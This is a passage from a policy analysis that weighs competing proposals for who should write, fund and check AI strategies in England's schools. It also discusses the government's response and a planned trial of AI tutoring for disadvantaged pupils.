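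People who want clearer guidance may want it to say opposite things. Sir Ian Bauckham, who heads the exams regulator Ofqual and gave evidence in September, told trust leaders in October that "outsourcing" students' thinking to AI was an "assault" on human potential. According to Tes' *Ofqual chief warns against ‘undiscriminating’ AI use in schools* (2026), he compared the danger with the harm done by giving young people unlimited access to smartphones. Two other countries have taken clearer positions than England, but opposite ones. Neil Selwyn of Monash University in Australia told the committee that Norway had announced a near ban on AI for children up to 13, while Peter Swallow, a committee member, described a visit to Estonia, where the government is promoting AI in schools.

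### Who would do the work

Three proposals go beyond clearer guidance. *Generation Ready* (Crowley-Carbery and West, 2026) sets out the Tony Blair Institute's case for a funded national plan. *Benefits of AI will be ‘squandered’ without urgent action, report warns* (Greensheets, 2026) reports that the historian Anthony Seldon and the venture capitalist Tim Bunting want an emergency unit in the department and tougher inspection. Samira Sadeghi, of the Confederation of School Trusts, argues in *AI is not primarily a tech issue. It’s a governance one* (2026) that the boards of schools and trusts should make sure AI is safe, ethical and accountable.

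Some of the entries under "who would pay" in this table are inferences from how schools normally meet such costs.

| Proposal | Who would write the plan | Who would pay | Who would check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer national rules | The department writes the rules, schools write any plan | The department for the rules, schools for staff time | Nobody new |
| National plan and fund | The department nationally, each school locally | Mostly the government | The department or its agents, when a school applies for money |
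| Emergency unit and inspection | The unit nationally, each school locally | The government for the unit, schools for their own plans | Ofsted |
| Oversight by boards | School or trust leaders | The school or trust | Governors or trustees |

Under all four proposals, someone in the school or trust still has to write the local plan. The proposals differ mainly in how much help that person gets and what happens if the plan is poor.

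### A national plan with money attached

Crowley-Carbery and West want the department to publish an AI action plan for all schools and set up an AI unit under a named senior official. The government would build a free AI teaching assistant for every school, following the example of New South Wales in Australia. Every school would have an AI lead. An "AI Readiness Fund" would give money only to schools with a clear and credible plan for using AI in teaching, learning and running the school.

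The fund would give headteachers an incentive to plan, which the law and inspection do not. But the schools most likely to win the money are those that already have a deputy head with time to write a good application. Crowley-Carbery and West worry about a divide between schools that move quickly on AI and schools that can't, and a competitive fund could widen it. To address this, they suggest letting schools revise their plans over several rounds, with advice and support from other schools. That would work only if the help reached the weakest applicants before the money ran out.

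The AI leads would be expensive too. Assuming a teacher costs about £60,000 a year to employ, giving one teacher in each of England's roughly 21,600 state schools half a day a week for the job would cost around £130 million a year. Small schools could reduce the cost by sharing a lead.

The institute's evidence that schools are behind is mixed. Crowley-Carbery and West cite a finding that only 8% of school leaders had made any organisational change because of generative AI, which is consistent with the low counts of schools with AI strategies. They also write that only 10% of state secondary schools teach pupils to use AI within subjects, but that figure, from a July 2025 Teacher Tapp poll, is a share of teachers. If those teachers were spread evenly, a secondary school with 60 teachers would have six of them, and every secondary school would teach pupils to use AI in some lessons.

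One estimate is that widespread use of AI in schools could eventually raise the UK's national income by about 6%. This assumes that AI will help pupils gain better qualifications, but trials so far have mostly shown that it saves teachers' time.

The former prime minister Tony Blair founded the institute, and one of its largest donors is the foundation of Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle. Oracle sells databases and cloud computing to governments. The institute also wants a secure digital identity for every pupil and a national system for analysing school data, and companies like Oracle bid for such projects. Teachers lack training regardless of who funds the institute, but ministers should look harder at the proposals that involve large contracts.

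### An emergency unit

Seldon and Bunting published their report on 22 September 2026 through Public First, a think tank that also does polling and research with other organisations, including the King's Trust, a youth charity. Public First's poll of 4,000 young people in England found that 87% had used an AI tool. Two-thirds thought schools and universities were responsible for teaching them to use AI, and 38% thought they were better at using it than their teachers.

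Only 9% of the young people polled thought schools and universities were preparing them "very well" for a future with AI. That figure leaves out anyone who chose a milder favourable answer, so it may make opinion look worse than it is. With 4,000 respondents, chance could move the poll's percentages by only about 1.5 points. A bigger limitation is that pupils can't see most of what a strategy covers. A 14-year-old knows whether a teacher has explained how chatbots work, but not whether the governors have approved a plan. The poll is therefore good evidence that young people want more teaching about AI, but weak evidence on who should write the strategy.

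The two authors' ten-point plan starts with a speech by the prime minister before the end of 2026. They also want the department to have a "rapid response unit" in place by 1 November to take charge of AI in education temporarily. *AI Taskforce needed in Department for Education, says report* (Lucas, 2026) adds that an outside expert would run the unit and that the department would lose its responsibility for AI in the meantime.

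The timetable gave ministers 40 days to find an expert, recruit staff and move the work. New units usually spend their first months on these tasks, and officials who already understand the product standards and the leadership toolkit might leave or stop making decisions while they waited. A temporary unit also has to hand all its work back. Seldon and Bunting reply that change in education policy has come only when a prime minister made it a personal priority. They may be right about large reforms, but schools asking whether pupils may use a chatbot for coursework need a clear answer, which the existing officials could write.

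The report's argument is stronger on exams. It proposes keeping a small number of supervised, high-stakes exams and replacing the rest with AI-supported assessment throughout the course. Whatever the merits of that design, Millbrook can't decide how its pupils earn their GCSEs. A school that plans to teach essay-writing with AI needs to know whether that approach will earn marks in the exam, and only national bodies can decide that.

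Both authors have interests in this area. Bunting is a founding partner of Balderton Capital, which invests in technology companies. Seldon, who used to run the private school Wellington College, co-founded the Institute for Ethical AI in Education in 2018 with the academic Rose Luckin and Priya Lakhani, the founder of the AI learning company CENTURY, according to the company's *Ethical AI for education report launched*. Luckin, who gave evidence to MPs in July, also runs a consultancy that advises schools and others on AI. The few people who advise on this subject have often worked together, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence than it looks.

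### Should Ofsted grade AI strategies?

Seldon and Bunting's most contentious proposal is for Ofsted to downgrade schools and colleges that are not carrying out an effective AI strategy. Inspection would probably lead more of them to write one, because headteachers take Ofsted seriously and because nearly all secondary schools in New Zealand have, or are writing, the one kind of AI policy that the authorities there require.

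The risk is that schools would write documents for inspectors and then ignore them. Some advice to schools already encourages such paperwork. Ofsted began using a new inspection framework in November 2025, and its toolkit sets no expectations for AI. Third Space Learning, which sells tutoring to schools, acknowledges this in *Ofsted Inspections and AI* but still tells leaders to keep a written record of all AI-related decisions, reviews and updates, and to review their policies every month if needed. Schools would get much more of this advice if their grades depended on the paperwork.

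If 98% of state schools had no strategy and each spent 80 hours a year on one, the estimate used earlier for Millbrook, the total would be about 1.7 million hours, or less than four hours a year for each state school teacher in England. The strategies would be worth the time if they improved teaching even slightly, but nobody has shown that they do.

Ofsted has the same problem. EdCentral's *How Ofsted will inspect the impact of AI use in schools* notes that the inspectorate lacks the evidence to define good use of AI. An inspector grading a strategy would therefore judge what is visible on paper, such as a named lead and a recent date. A headteacher who had cautiously kept AI away from younger pupils might score worse than one who had bought five products. Ofsted also inspects only some private schools, so most of the private sector, which is furthest ahead, would not face the new test.

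Supporters could reasonably reply that schools shouldn't have to wait for perfect evidence, since inspectors already judge leadership and behaviour without randomised trials for everything they look at. But that is a better argument for asking questions than for grading a document. Inspectors can already ask leaders about AI, and what they find about its effect on pupils could "inform" enforcement action, according to EdCentral's *Ofsted reveals how it will inspect schools’ AI use*. If they routinely asked what a tool was for and how leaders knew it was working, a school with a useful one-page plan would do better than one with thirty unread pages.

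### Leaving it to boards

Sadeghi is director of trust governance at the Confederation of School Trusts, which represents academy trusts. She writes that most people who comment on AI think it is amazing, think it is terrifying, or think the government needs to tell schools what to do. She finds none of these positions particularly helpful. She thinks board members don't need to be experts, but it is their job to hold leaders to account for AI as they do for money and safety.

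One of her reasons is that suppliers are adding AI to products schools already use, often without anyone at the school asking for it. National guidance can't list every one of these products, and a policy that covers only chatbots will miss them. Trustees could ask once a term for a list of software that has gained AI features, with the name of the person who checked each product.

They could also ask about cost, the part of AI that most boards are already equipped to oversee. Kester Brewin, a former teacher who works at the Institute for the Future of Work but was speaking in a personal capacity, told the Education Committee in July that the cost of AI could jump suddenly, as the price of oil can. That cost depends on how much text a system processes. A school whose teachers relied on a tool could use up its allowance in March, then have to stop using it or pay a much higher price for more.

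The proposal's weakness is the boards. Governors and trustees are mostly unpaid volunteers who meet a few times a term and rely on the headteacher or chief executive for information. If the executive doesn't know that staff are putting pupils' records into free chatbots, the board won't know either. In the ISC Research survey of international schools, nearly two-thirds of governing bodies had little or no involvement in AI strategy. Boards would need a short set of standard questions and someone outside the senior team to help them judge the answers. A large trust can afford that help, but a village primary would probably need its council, its diocese or the department to provide it.

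The confederation unsurprisingly prefers this arrangement, because its members would keep more freedom than under a national plan. The arrangement is also the cheapest of the proposals and the only one a school could start this term without waiting for ministers.

### What teachers would decide

A plan approved by a board or announced by a minister still has to work in a classroom. In July 2026 the Education Policy Institute, a research organisation, and the NEU, the largest teaching union, brought together trust leaders, academics and other specialists to discuss this. *How can we empower teachers to use AI without undermining their professionalism* (2026), the institute's summary of the event, starts from the premise that teachers have taken up AI faster than many schools could write suitable policies. It also reports that half of teachers in the NEU's survey had a school policy on AI use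 "for staff and students". This slightly overstates the coverage, because that half includes teachers whose school had a policy for only one of the two groups.

The event's two concerns were teachers' professionalism and their relationships with students. Monis-Weston told MPs that professionalism matters even when the AI does a good job, because planning a lesson prepares a teacher to teach it and marking books shows her what the class has misunderstood. A strategy that measured only time saved would count the loss of that thinking as a gain. Selwyn, whose team is studying how Australian teachers use these tools, said most of them work hard to make the output fit their classes, so they don't necessarily save time. He also worried that employers could use the technology to monitor teachers or replace some of their skilled work.

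Under this approach, school leaders would write the plan with their staff, which would take up meeting time, and teachers would do much of the checking. Brewin told the committee that AI has had the best results in workplaces where managers discuss it with people at every level. The NEU has an interest in giving its members more say. Teachers also can't decide everything alone, because the rules on cheating and the protection of pupils' data need to be the same in every classroom. Leaders could set those rules for everyone and let teachers choose whether to use AI to plan lessons.

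### How the government has replied

In September, a government spokesperson replied to Seldon and Bunting that the new education secretary, Lucy Powell, was leading reforms to prepare young people for a rapidly changing world. The spokesperson said the refreshed curriculum would concentrate on basic skills such as speaking and maths, and would teach digital skills and how to spot disinformation. The reply, as Greensheets quotes it, did not mention the rapid response unit or the proposal for Ofsted.

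This reply is about what pupils will learn, while the government's other AI work is mostly about products. A written answer published on Parallel Parliament's *Education* lists a five-point plan for AI in education, a store of curriculum content for developers, tests of how well AI systems perform, and "testbeds" where schools try out technology. John Roberts, interim chief executive of Oak National Academy, gave MPs a similar list in July and said that "the ingredients of a good AI strategy for education are assembling". These projects should give schools safer and better tools, but they don't help a headteacher decide whether to use any of them or who should be in charge.

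The group AI in Education said the government's curriculum reforms fell short of a comprehensive national strategy. It warned that without a coordinated framework, provision would stay as uneven as it is now.

MPs on the committee questioned Powell for the first time on 4 November, three days after Seldon and Bunting's deadline for the unit. By early December there appears to have been no announcement of the unit, a duty on schools to have an AI strategy, or AI grades from Ofsted. The committee doesn't seem to have published its recommendations either. Governments normally take about two months to answer a select committee's report, so a formal reply is unlikely before February 2027.

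### AI tutors

The government has gone furthest in setting strategy on AI tutoring, where ministers have chosen both the purpose and the pupils. *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* (Kenney, 2026) reports that the Department for Education will trial tutoring tools in schools. The department says the scheme could benefit up to 450,000 disadvantaged pupils in years 9 and 10 (ages 13 to 15) within two years, which would be an average of nearly 130 in each of England's roughly 3,500 state secondary schools. The education and technology departments jointly run the programme, the prime minister's office sponsors it, and eight providers are helping to design the tools.

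Human tutors told Schools Week that the tools might lack human oversight and put children at risk. The tutors have a reason to object because they could lose work to AI, but Roberts, the senior official responsible for the programme, gave MPs an example of the same danger. A pupil might ask an AI tutor for help with *Romeo and Juliet*, which ends with the suicides of two teenagers. The tool would have to distinguish an ordinary question about the plot from a sign that the pupil was in trouble, and alert an adult if it found such a sign.

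The size of the benefit to disadvantaged pupils is also uncertain. Monis-Weston said that many promising early studies had counted only the children who used the tools properly. Suppose a school offers a tutor to 100 pupils, and the 20 who use it as intended make three extra months of progress while the others make none. A study of the 20 would report a gain of three months, but the average across all 100 pupils would be about 18 days. Even the three months could be misleading, because the 20 may have been the keenest pupils to begin with. Crowley-Carbery and West cite a result of this kind, in which American pupils who used the Khan Academy website for at least 18 hours a year made 20% more progress in maths than expected.

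Monis-Weston generally approved of the government's approach, but worried that schools which can't recruit specialist teachers would get AI tutors instead, and that pupils with the least support at home would then have less human contact at school. Luckin suggested having a teaching assistant use the AI tutor to work out how to help a child, which a small project in Manchester is already trying. This keeps the relationship between child and adult but costs more, because the school still has to employ the assistant.

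Oak's experience with Aila, its lesson-planning assistant, shows why the programme needs independent checks. Roberts told MPs in July that Aila saved the teachers who used it about three hours a week, based on Oak's own evidence. Three months later, the Education Endowment Foundation's trial found a saving of 49 minutes. Nearly a fifth of the teachers in that trial never opened the tool, but even if the others accounted for all the time saved, they gained only about an hour each. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the trial covered only primary teachers and let the comparison group use other AI tools. Still, Oak's estimate was roughly three times as high, even though Oak is publicly funded and has nothing to sell.

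If Millbrook gets the tutors, its leaders must decide which lessons pupils will miss to use them, who will read the alerts about worrying conversations, and what result would justify continuing after the trial. The government can pay for the software and choose the year groups, but it can't make those school-level decisions centrally.
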